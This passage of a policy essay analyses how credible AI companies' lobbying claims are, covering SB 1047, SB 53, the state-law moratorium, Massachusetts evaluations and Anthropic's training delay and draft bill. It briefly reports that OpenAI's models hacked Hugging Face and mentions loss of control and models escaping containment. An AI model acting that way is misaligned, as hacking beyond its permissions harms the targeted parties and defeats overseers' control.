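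Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, point to a similar argument from AI companies, that methods of evaluating AI risk are still immature. In 2023, OpenAI told the US government that it should help develop these "nascent" methods. A year later, Anthropic cited their "nascency" as a reason not to make California's SB 1047 too prescriptive. Yew and Judge argue that this language steers regulators towards voluntary standards. The argument is still more informative than a complaint that regulation stifles innovation, because it should lose force as the methods improve. If a company still makes it once reliable evaluations exist, regulators will have reason to discount it.

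### Submissions to the AI Action Plan docket

The difference between a checkable claim and general opposition is easier to see within a single docket. The White House's February 2025 request for advice on a national AI Action Plan drew more than 10,000 comments (White House, *American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House’s AI Action Plan*, 2025). The request contained no proposed rule, and it invited complaints about regulation. One of its aims was to avoid unnecessary burdens, according to the docket's official page (NITRD, *Comments Received in Response to*).

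OpenAI (2025), Anthropic (2025) and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a business lobby, all began by agreeing with the administration's aims. Officials could learn nothing from this, since companies with very different views had the same reason to say it. The two AI companies' specific claims and proposals were more useful:

| Statement | Company | Can officials check it? | What kind of statement is it? |
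|---|---|---|---|
| States had introduced 781 AI bills so far in 2025 | OpenAI | Yes, by counting them | A fact used to oppose a whole group of bills |
| State laws could impose burdensome requirements | OpenAI | Not without a cost figure | Opposition only |
| The price of using its models fell about 150-fold from early 2023 to mid-2024 | OpenAI | Yes, from published prices | A fact |
| Export controls should vary with the risk that a country will divert chips | OpenAI | Partly, from customs and enforcement records | A ranking |
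| The US should build 50 gigawatts of power capacity for AI | Anthropic | Partly, from companies' building plans | A request with a figure |
| Powerful AI will probably arrive in late 2026 or early 2027 | Anthropic | Yes, once the date has passed | A forecast |

OpenAI came closest to blanket opposition on state laws. It wanted the federal government to protect companies from state rules on the security of the most advanced models, in return for voluntary cooperation. It named SB 1047 as an example but did not say which of the 781 bills would do the most damage. The number alone is weak evidence, because many bills never become law and a bill that mentions AI may not restrict it. Officials would have learned more from a list of the five most damaging bills, with reasons.

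OpenAI supported some export controls and opposed others. It wanted to keep the existing three-tier system for sorting countries, but to move more countries into the top tier and remove the limits on how much computing power they could buy. It accepted security requirements for data centers in those countries and stricter controls on countries that had let chips reach China. Officials could infer that OpenAI objected more to the limits on computing power than to the security requirements. Its support for keeping American AI out of China and banning Chinese chips abroad is weaker evidence of candor, because those measures would also hurt its competitors.

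Anthropic asked for more government capacity to test AI models, according to *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy*, a summary on an online forum. OpenAI also wanted the government to help evaluate models, but only with companies that volunteered. In Rasmusen's model, there is less bluffing when checking claims is easier, so a government with its own testing staff could get more honest comments from both companies, including on subjects it never tested.

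The 50 gigawatts that Anthropic requested is about 4% of US generating capacity, according to the same summary. Officials could easily check that percentage, but they would need the companies' own plans to judge whether AI required so much. The forecast of powerful AI supported the request, which gave Anthropic a reason to name an early date. But the company also defined powerful AI in its own summary of the submission, as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The period it named has now begun, so officials can compare the forecast with what AI systems can do and decide how much weight to give the company's next one.

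## Objections to two California AI safety bills

A company's comments on a single docket show what it wanted, but not whether it would have objected less to a milder proposal. Two California bills allow a rough test of this. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both to address catastrophic risks from the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, a year later. SB 53 was much weaker, so groups whose objections depend on a bill's content should have objected to it less.

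### How the bills differed

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on August 28, 2024 (Morgan Lewis, *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers*, 2024), and the legislature then sent it to Newsom. The table compares that bill with SB 53 as it stood in September 2025, using an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
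|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train | Over 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duties | Write a safety plan before training, be able to shut the model down, test it and add safeguards before release | Publish a safety plan and follow it, publish a report with each new model, report serious incidents |
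| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Outside audits | Yes | No |
| Checks on cloud computing customers | Yes | No |
| Highest penalty for developers | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

Under SB 1047, the penalty for the cheapest covered model could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a second. A developer might also have shared liability for foreseeable harm that someone else caused with its model, depending partly on how good its safety plan was. Under SB 53, the state can fine a large developer that doesn't publish the required documents, report incidents or follow its own plan, but the bill adds no liability for the harm itself.

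Legislators also weakened SB 53 as it moved through the legislature. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed annual audits starting in 2030 and a revenue threshold of $100 million. By September, legislators had dropped the audits, raised the threshold to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee said these changes responded to opponents' concerns.

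### Who objected to each bill

The positions below come from the committee's analyses and the organizations' letters. Google's and Meta's positions come from their letters against SB 1047, as quoted in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024).

| Organization | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Support if amended, later judged it probably worth its costs | Support |
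| OpenAI | Oppose | No registered position, though a later news report said it had opposed the bill |
| Google | Wrote against it | No registered position |
| Meta | Wrote against it | No registered position |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Oppose | No registered position |
| California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) | Oppose | Oppose unless amended |
| TechNet, a trade association | Oppose | Oppose unless amended |
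| Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) | Oppose | Oppose unless amended |
| Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group | Oppose | Oppose |

Three associations softened their position between the two bills, which is the best evidence that industry opposition was not simply a reflex. In August 2024, a coalition led by CalChamber told legislators that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix SB 1047 (California Chamber of Commerce, *Floor Alert*, 2024). A year later, CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA thanked legislators for improving SB 53. They also asked for 60 days to correct violations, more flexible deadlines for incident reports, and no responsibility for models that unrelated companies had substantially modified. Legislators could have accepted any of these requests without accepting the others.

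Some individual critics also treated the two bills differently. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had criticized SB 1047, praised the drafters of SB 53 in August 2025 for their restraint and respect for technical reality.

Associations can also soften their position for tactical reasons. Newsom had commissioned the expert report on which SB 53 was based, so opponents had less reason to expect another veto and more reason to bargain. Suppose a legislator thinks an association is equally likely to judge bills by their content or to oppose them by reflex, and that one that judges by content would soften its position on a weaker bill 80% of the time. If a reflexive association would soften only 20% of the time, seeing an association soften should raise the legislator's estimate that it judges by content from 50% to 80%. If bargaining would lead a reflexive association to soften 60% of the time,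 the estimate should rise only to 57%.

The changes to SB 53 between July and September 2025 provide a second test. This time, the three associations kept the same formal position. This is only weak evidence that their opposition was reflexive, because the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

The associations' complaints about the bills' scope are harder to interpret. In 2024, the coalition complained that SB 1047 was "not limited to large developers". In 2025, after legislators had raised the revenue threshold, the three associations objected that SB 53 overlooked small developers with dangerous models. Wiener could reasonably have concluded that the associations would object to any scope he chose. But they had also argued in 2024 that computing power and cost were poor measures of danger, and Newsom's expert group agreed that a developer's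 size was a poor guide to it, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential model.

The coalition's complaint about computing power proved correct. It warned in 2024 that more efficient models could escape the rules, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Newsom made a similar point about smaller models when he vetoed SB 1047, yet SB 53 kept the same computing threshold. The coalition had made its warning easier to overlook by including it in a letter that called the whole bill beyond repair.

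Of the groups in the table, Chamber of Progress comes closest to blanket opposition. It and its allies called SB 1047 "fundamentally flawed and mistargeted" even after the legislature amended it, according to the R Street Institute's *Elon Musk, OpenAI, Anthropic differ on California’s AI safety bill*. It then opposed SB 53 outright. Two objections are too few to establish a pattern, since a group that accepts one proposal in five would still oppose two in a row 64% of the time.

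Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz did not necessarily accept SB 53 just because their positions on it are missing, since a company can let a trade association object on its behalf. Wiener (2024) told Representative Zoe Lofgren that some of the technology companies opposing SB 1047 also opposed some or all of the roughly 30 other AI bills then before the legislature. That would be good evidence of blanket opposition, but Wiener did not name the companies or say which bills each one opposed.

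### Two letters on SB 1047

On July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the legislature that it did not support SB 1047 as written but would if legislators made six main changes and nine smaller ones. The table tracks five of these requests through to SB 53.

| Anthropic's request | SB 1047 after the August amendments | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the planned Frontier Model Division | Dropped, but another agency took over some of its powers | No such division |
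| Limit enforcement before any harm occurs | Much narrower | Mainly for failing to publish, report or follow a plan |
| Drop the checks on cloud customers | Kept | None |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident, not 72 hours | Unchanged | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life |
| Leave contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Anthropic still found the rules too broad | Employees only |

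After the amendments, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on August 21 that the bill was about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had wanted. It now believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It also listed its remaining concerns, including the state's power to seek a court order against a developer before any harm had occurred.

A legislator could learn from these letters which provisions Anthropic considered essential and which it wanted removed. Anthropic viewed the bill more favorably after it changed in the direction Anthropic had asked for. This made the company's remaining complaints more informative, much as ranking a bill's provisions is more informative than condemning them all. Anthropic also drew on experience to explain some of its requests. When it first applied its own safety policy to a product launch, it found many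 ambiguities, even though its leaders had spent months drafting the policy.

The most valuable statement may have been that companies like Anthropic could probably manage the cost of complying. Anthropic would have had to comply, so it had no obvious reason to understate that cost. But it already had a safety policy of the kind the bill required, so it might have spent less on complying than some rivals. Its amendments would also have given the state less power over it. Neither letter estimated the cost in money or staff time, so legislators still couldn't tell how large the burden would be.

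OpenAI (2024) also sent its letter on August 21, but it objected mainly to a state regulating frontier models at all. It mentioned SB 1047's safety plans, enforcement by the Attorney General and new oversight board, but only to argue that these belonged with the federal government. It did not discuss the amendments legislators had just made. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticize "a single provision of the bill", as reported in PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*.

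That criticism is largely fair, and it means the letter gave Wiener no way to improve the bill. OpenAI could have sent almost the same letter about a much milder bill. A legislator could still learn from the letter that amendments were unlikely to win OpenAI's support. Knowing that saves time in negotiations but doesn't help in deciding what the bill should contain.

OpenAI accepted that states could regulate deepfakes and bias in hiring, and it named three federal bills it supported, so it did not oppose all AI regulation. As OpenAI described them, the bills would have backed a federal AI safety institute, widened access to research computing and paid for AI education. None of them would obviously have restricted OpenAI, so its support was weak evidence that it would accept a binding federal law.

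The case for federal action was a good reason to reject SB 1047 only if Congress would act. Wiener agreed that a federal law would be better but doubted that one would pass. Anthropic, writing on the same day as OpenAI, also worried that Congress would not act in time. OpenAI pointed to bills in Congress but did not estimate when a binding law might pass, which was what state legislators most needed to know.

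OpenAI may have been more specific in private. It had discussed the bill with Wiener's office for several months, and state filings showed that it had hired lobbyists, according to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*. If its staff raised detailed objections in those discussions, Wiener learned more than the public letter suggests, but nobody outside the discussions could check those objections.

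OpenAI also cited the opposition of Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress. In *Lies and deception*, the journalist Lovely points out that Pelosi had cited a letter from some of those members, and argues that the letter contained false claims. If it did, a legislator who counted the members, Pelosi and OpenAI as three separate warnings would have counted some of the same mistakes three times. Lovely strongly favors the bill, but a legislator could check who cited whom by reading the letters.

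### Disputed claims about SB 1047

Some disagreements were about what the bill's text meant. The startup incubator Y Combinator claimed that software developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". In a July letter, Wiener (2024) called this false because perjury requires knowingly lying, so an honest mistake about a model's risks would not count.

The bill required developers to certify, under penalty of perjury, how much harm a model might cause. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) conceded that perjury generally requires purposeful conduct, but argued that because such estimates are imprecise, lawyers would tell companies to list every conceivable risk, making the certificates less useful. This prediction is plausible, because if every developer lists every risk, the state can't use the certificates to tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Y Combinator's claim was wrong,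 but there was still a good reason to change the provision, and the August amendments addressed the perjury penalty.

Wiener also misstated, or at least oversimplified, when the Attorney General could sue. He wrote in his July letter that the Attorney General could do so only if a developer had neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe had then occurred. Three weeks later, Anthropic wrote that the state could seek large penalties even if nobody had been harmed. Andreessen Horowitz also pointed to the Attorney General's power to have a model shut down or deleted. Anthropic's reading deserves particular weight because the company supported the bill's aims and had no general interest in discrediting it.

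The two sides disagreed about three other parts of the bill:

- **Emergency shutdown.** Wiener said a developer only had to be able to shut down models in its possession, so the duty would not apply to open models that other people had downloaded. Andreessen Horowitz replied that the text limited the duty in this way only for modified versions of a model, not for the original.
- **Startups.** Wiener said the bill covered only models that cost over $100 million to train, or that a developer had modified using a huge amount of computing power. Andreessen Horowitz said startups' training costs routinely passed $100 million. Its evidence was that several had raised more than that from investors, which does not show that they spent it on training a single model.
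- **Companies outside California.** Wiener said the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state. Andreessen Horowitz said the text contained no such condition, so developers could escape the bill by moving away. The firm also argued that the bill placed a tremendous burden on commerce between states, which would be less likely if companies could avoid it so easily.

Legislative lawyers could have settled most of these questions by reading the text, and could have fixed any gap in the shutdown duty or the bill's reach with a short amendment. Andreessen Horowitz's objections were therefore useful even where they were debatable. Wiener had asked the firm and Y Combinator for detailed proposals a month earlier, but Andreessen Horowitz offered no replacement wording.

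In Rasmusen's lobbying model, lobbyists bluff less when their claims are easy to check, yet Y Combinator made a claim that Wiener could easily refute. It may have been addressing startup founders as well as legislators. Wiener accused it of trying to frighten founders, who were less likely than legislators to read the bill and could themselves put pressure on legislators.

### Predictions that companies would leave

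OpenAI predicted that SB 1047 would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Wiener called this a "tired argument" because moving would not free a company from the bill, according to Fortune (2024). He also said similar predictions about California's data privacy law had been wrong. Andreessen Horowitz replied that Apple and Meta had recently withheld AI products from the European Union because of its regulations. Those decisions show that companies may withhold products from a regulated market, but not that they will relocate.

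The one report of a company changing its plans was The Digital Insider's *OpenAI warns California’s AI bill threatens US innovation*, which said that OpenAI had paused an expansion of its San Francisco offices because of uncertainty about regulation. Pausing an expansion is a much smaller step than leaving, and the report relied on unnamed sources.

AI research in California continued after SB 53 took effect in January 2026. OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, launched GPT-6 Astra that year, and Anthropic released several new Claude models. Senator Scott Wiener and the legislators who wrote similar laws in New York and Illinois worried that development was moving too fast. In *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Wiener's office, they urged companies to agree to pace development until safety research caught up.

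New model releases don't show whether any companies moved staff out of California or any founders chose another state. To find out, researchers would need to compare AI jobs, new companies and investment in California with those in other states, before and after SB 53. They would also have to separate the law's effect from that of the AI boom, which could hide a small loss.

Even if no company left California because of SB 53, the predictions that SB 1047 would drive companies out could still have been right. Opponents mostly blamed SB 1047's liability provisions, its shutdown requirement and the power to penalize developers before any harm occurred. SB 53 dropped or greatly reduced these provisions. Anthropic said SB 53 would formalize what it and many other frontier companies already did, so those companies had little reason to move. Because Newsom vetoed SB 1047, nobody can observe what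 companies would have done under it.

SB 53 is a fairer test of OpenAI's broader argument, because OpenAI objected to state regulation of frontier models in general, which includes SB 53. If even mild state laws of this kind drive away talent, the loss should eventually appear in California's figures. OpenAI did not say how large the loss would be or how soon it would come, so a small or delayed one could still fit its prediction.

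The new law should also provide some evidence about its benefits and drawbacks. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries of the serious incidents that developers report. If developers often need to correct reports they filed within 15 days, that would support the trade associations' complaint that the deadline is too rigid.

But those summaries may contain very little, partly because of changes legislators made to satisfy opponents. Under the July 2025 version of SB 53, developers would have had to report a loss of control over a model that caused death, injury or property damage. The September version removed property damage. When OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold. The earlier wording might have covered the hack if it counted as a loss of control and had damaged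 Hugging Face's property. It is unclear who asked for the change, but a narrow, successful objection of this kind can deprive regulators of information too.

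## Costly acts by AI companies: spending, breaks with the industry and concessions

A letter about a bill costs a company almost nothing. Some AI companies have gone further by paying for campaigns, breaking with their own trade association or delaying a model. How much a regulator learns from such acts depends on how much the company gave up and on who else would have been willing to give up as much.

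CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, provides a framework for this in *Decoding Intentions*. It defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down or breaks its word. Its four kinds differ mainly in when the sender pays:

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | If it breaks a public commitment | Publicly promising to test AI models |
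| Sunk costs | At the start | Building a testing facility |
| Installment costs | Later, for as long as the commitment lasts | Letting outsiders keep verifying its systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start, though it can offset them over time | Investing in models that are easier to interpret |

The framework is mainly about intentions, such as whether a company will keep a promise. A regulator weighing a rule also needs to know whether the company's claims about the rule are true. Suppose a company publicly vowed to leave a state if a bill passed. Legislators would take the threat more seriously, but they would learn nothing about whether the bill was unworkable. An act is evidence for the company's claim only if it meets the separating condition from the lobbying models, which is that only a company whose claim is true would find the act worthwhile.

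### Spending on campaigns

In June 2025, when Congress was considering a ban on state AI laws, the lobbying group American Edge said it was spending at least $1 million on advertisements supporting the ban, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. American Edge has received tens of millions of dollars from Meta. Two months later, Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited amounts on elections), launched with more than $100 million. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

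These sums are good evidence that the backers care about AI policy, but they are little help in judging whether state AI laws are harmful. A company that would save as much by blocking sensible laws as by blocking disastrous ones has the same reason to pay for either campaign.

Lobbying totals are even harder to interpret. Companies report their federal lobbying as a quarterly sum with a list of issues, and they don't have to state how much they spent on each bill or which side they took. Their reports can therefore look the same whether they spent $1 million trying to improve a bill or to defeat it.

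Supporters of regulation spend money too. Anthropic sponsored a survey of 1,264 Massachusetts voters in the summer of 2026, while the state senate was preparing AI safety rules. State House News Service's *Poll* (2026) reports that 75% supported making the largest AI companies assess catastrophic risks, publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Legislators could learn about public opinion from this, but the reported questions did not cover the outside evaluations that later divided the industry. Anthropic's employees also gave more than $64,000 to Massachusetts candidates and committees (Beale, 2026, *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*). These donations came from individuals, and the sum would have been too small to prove anything even if the company had paid it.

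### The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws

American Edge promoted a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in its ads. The House passed the moratorium by one vote in May 2025 as part of a large budget bill. In the Senate's version, states that didn't comply would lose access to $500 million in new broadband grants, and states that took the new money would risk losing their share of a further $42.5 billion. Negotiators shortened the moratorium to five years, but the Senate then voted 99–1 to remove it.

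The moratorium is the clearest case of opposition to AI rules regardless of their content. Public Citizen, a consumer group, found that it would probably override more than 200 state laws. Forty state attorneys general warned that these included laws on sexually explicit deepfakes, rent-setting algorithms and automated phone scams. Legislators could not tell from a company's support for the moratorium which of the 200 laws the company thought harmful. The moratorium would also have prevented states from trying different rules, which is one of the few ways to find out what a rule costs.

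But most companies had publicly asked for something narrower. In their submissions to the AI Action Plan docket, Andreessen Horowitz called for overriding state restrictions on model development, and Google called for a national framework for frontier models. TechNet, a trade association, suggested a moratorium only on state laws about developing frontier models, and only until national standards existed. An unnamed technology lobbyist told Obsolete that the broader ban came from Andreessen Horowitz, and that other companies wanted it too but feared looking greedy. If this single anonymous account is right, the other companies' public requests understated their opposition to state rules.

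Anthropic broke with the others. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" in a newspaper article, and a year later the company was still urging Congress not to block state laws before federal standards existed, according to The American Bazaar (2026). But Anthropic was a member of TechNet, so a legislator who assumed that TechNet spoke for all its members would have misread Anthropic's position.

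Supporters of the moratorium argued that companies faced a "patchwork" of conflicting state laws. A journalist from Obsolete asked Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian think tank, for two laws that required incompatible things. Chilson pointed to 57 different definitions of AI in state legislation but gave no example of a direct conflict. Companies can usually comply with all the laws by following the strictest one.

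Laws can still be expensive without conflicting. If each of 50 states required its own annual report costing $200,000, a company would spend $10 million a year on reports that mostly repeated one another. The patchwork argument is therefore reasonable, but it is about how much the laws differ and applies to good and bad laws alike. It should also lose its force if the states copy each other. A legislator could test it by asking a company which state's law it would accept nationwide.

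*The AI Industry's Revealed Preference for a State Patchwork* argues that if the patchwork of state laws were an existential threat, companies would accept substantial federal rules in exchange for overriding it. Instead, they first asked for a ten-year ban and offered nothing in return, and they have mostly not named federal rules they would accept.

This is better evidence than the companies' warnings, but refusing a trade also makes sense for a company that expects to win without one. Suppose acceptable federal rules would cost the industry $200 million, the patchwork would cost it *P*, and it has a probability *p* of getting rid of state laws for free. If it gets only one chance to trade, it should refuse whenever

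$$(1-p)\,P < 200 \text{ million dollars}$$

If companies have a 60% chance of winning without concessions, refusing to make any is reasonable when the patchwork of state laws would cost them less than $500 million. At a 10% chance, that threshold falls to about $222 million. The industry's refusal in early 2025, when the moratorium came close to passing, was therefore weak evidence that it could tolerate state laws. Refusing after the 99–1 vote was stronger evidence, though a White House order in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court renewed companies' hope of winning without concessions.

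The essay also cites record investment in AI as a sign that state laws do little harm. This is less convincing, because investment might have been even higher without those laws.

By September 2026, senators were drafting a bill that would make this kind of trade. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would override state AI laws but impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Legislators should learn much more from companies' responses to such a bill than from their support for the moratorium, because companies would have to weigh one set of rules against another.

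### Breaks in the common front

In July 2026, the Massachusetts Senate passed an economic development bill that would require leading AI developers to undergo independent reviews of their models' catastrophic risks at least every 120 days. The findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt development. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) contrasts this with Illinois, which requires an outside audit only once a year, mainly to check that developers follow their own safety guidelines.

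Anthropic called the Massachusetts AI safety bill "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Both opponents gave reasons specific enough for legislators to check against the bill's text.

OpenAI warned that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people from the risks legislators feared. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment with the same 120-day requirement, does not make developers wait for a review before they release a model. Any delay would have to come from the staff time and model access that evaluators need, and OpenAI could estimate both. Its head of state policy instead compared the reviews to taking a car's engine apart and putting it back together, which doesn't help legislators judge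 how much time or access the reviews would require.

Google objected that no testing standards exist yet, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Information. The amendment partly supports this objection. The evaluation requirement could take effect on January 1, 2027, but the state's attorney general would have a year after the law took effect to draw up an evaluation plan, including standards for who may act as an evaluator, so the first evaluations could come before those standards. Legislators could fix this by changing a date, but there would still be no standard for the tests themselves.

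In August, OpenAI asked legislators to copy the Illinois law, so it was willing to accept annual audits. It later said it also wanted the federal government to handle independent assessments, which is an objection to any state's version. If Massachusetts copied Illinois, OpenAI's response would show which objection mattered more to it.

Anthropic's support resembles Honda's break with the American carmakers. It suggests at least one developer expects to be able to handle the reviews, but Anthropic may find them easier than its rivals do because it already had outside evaluators working at the company by November. Legislators could ask those evaluators how much staff time their work takes.

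The House's version of the bill has no AI provisions, and negotiators from the two chambers have been working on a compromise since July 30. The bill will lapse if they don't finish by January 5, 2027 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI let companies express more than support or opposition, because they could sign its chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security separately. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Regulators could infer that xAI objected more to the other two chapters, and such a ranking remains credible even from a biased company. Meta refused to sign any of the code, so its decision did not show which chapters it objected to most. But signing also made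 it easier for companies to show that they were complying with the EU's AI Act, so a signature does not prove that a company thought the code was good policy.

### Calls for regulation and a training delay

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that, within nine hours on September 12, 2026, the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace of development. Developers usually gain from moving fast, so a regulator should pay attention when they ask to slow down. But because the statements came so close together, they are more like one joint warning than four independent ones.

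A company also risks little by asking for regulation if nobody expects it to happen. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes the industry's warnings as meeting political intransigence in Washington. Bolt's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reports that Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, replied that the labs did not need the government's permission to slow down.

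Sacks has a point, because a lab that slows down on its own gives up more than one that only asks for a law. But a lab can sincerely want every lab to slow down and still refuse to go first, because its rivals would take its customers and the overall danger might hardly change. So slowing down alone would be fairly strong evidence that a lab meant what it said, but carrying on at full speed is only weak evidence that it didn't.

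At the end of November, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei (2026) disclosed the delay and, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and government power over the pace of development.

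The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled what these steps would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives its median estimates:

| Step | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week training delay, with other research continuing | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later |
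| 60–90-day wait of the same kind | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei suggested the 60–90-day wait for legislation. The estimates for both assume that developers keep to the wait throughout a period of very fast progress. Lifland thinks the 2–3-day figure is slightly too low and stresses that the effects of the 60–90-day wait are highly uncertain.

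A delay that does little for public safety can still be a good signal if the company gives up a lot by delaying. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Outsiders can't easily check how much the company is giving up. In a discussion of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one commenter asked whether Anthropic had just reached a natural gap between training runs and would use its computers for later stages of training. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

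Suppose a legislator thinks Anthropic is equally likely to be willing or unwilling to give up revenue for safety. Suppose also that a willing company would announce a release delay for safety 60% of the time, while an unwilling one would do so 30% of the time, and only when a gap between releases was coming anyway. The announcement would then raise the legislator's estimate that Anthropic is willing from 50% to 67%. If outside evaluators could confirm that the company had really changed its plans, so that an unwilling company could present a gap as a safety delay only 5% of the time, the estimate would rise to 92%.

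Even if confirmed, the delay would be better evidence of Anthropic's priorities than of the danger of its models, since Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted it. It could also help regulators estimate how much a mandatory delay would hurt a developer. If Anthropic starts six weeks late and still keeps its customers and its position, the claim that even a short wait would ruin a developer would be weaker. The comparison is imperfect because a company can choose the least harmful time for a voluntary delay, and a law might not allow that.

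### Whether large companies gain from regulation

Sacks called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). On this view, a large company concedes nothing by supporting regulation, because the rules hurt its competitors more. The R Street Institute bases a similar argument on the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists support a ban on alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers support it because it removes their legal competition. In AI, safety groups would be the Baptists and the large developers the bootleggers.

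An audit that costs $20 million a year takes 0.04% of revenue at a company with $50 billion in annual sales, but 4% at one with $500 million. The larger company might gladly pay for the audit if the requirement drives the smaller one out of business. This argument is weaker for rules that exempt small companies, as most of the duties in SB 53 do.

Commercial self-interest also explains some acts better than others. If the Massachusetts evaluations mainly protected large developers, we would expect Google and OpenAI to have supported them too. Anthropic has also recommended a lower computing threshold for California's law, a change it expects to burden Anthropic more than most rivals. A mandatory wait before using new models for AI research is harder to judge. It would most hinder the company whose models speed up research the most, but it could also protect that company's lead by holding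 back everyone behind it.

R Street shows that large developers have a motive to seek burdensome rules, but it does not measure whether any AI rule has worked this way. Critics can also easily allege regulatory capture whenever a company supports a rule. Someone who took a company's opposition as proof that a rule was harmful, and its support as proof of capture, would reject every rule and learn nothing from the company. The allegation becomes informative when critics name a provision that small rivals can't afford, because legislators can then check the cost or add an exemption.

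Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers product liability to government approval as a way to discipline AI companies. This position is more specific than opposition to all rules, so legislators can compare liability with approval, including which would be harder on small companies.

A leaked document provides better evidence of what Anthropic wanted from Congress. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares it with the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July:

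- **Evaluators.** Both bills require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's draft let them certify themselves and set no standards for them.
- **Blocking a model.** The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm from blocking the model, but the draft did not tell it to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market.
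- **State laws.** Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53. Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on AI systems that escape containment.

Anthropic's draft bill is hard to reconcile with the company's public position. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic had argued that the government should be able to block or deter deployments that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a safety group, said the bill made him "viscerally angry". According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that the draft did not include everything the company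 wanted to see become law. Cimino also called the draft's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

The draft does not fit the theory of raising rivals' costs very well either. A company that wanted to burden small competitors would demand strict, expensive audits, whereas self-certified evaluators would compete to offer cheap and easy ones. Hashim more plausibly explains the draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself from arbitrary enforcement after being a target of the executive branch. In that case, Anthropic's objection to broad government power was probably sincere, and legislators could have learned more from it if the company had made it in public.

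The leak also shows why a regulator should give more weight to draft legislation than to general statements of support. A company commits to very little by calling for government power to block dangerous models. When it drafts a bill, it has to specify who decides, on what evidence and how decisions can be appealed, so others can see how much government power it would accept.

### Outside assessors

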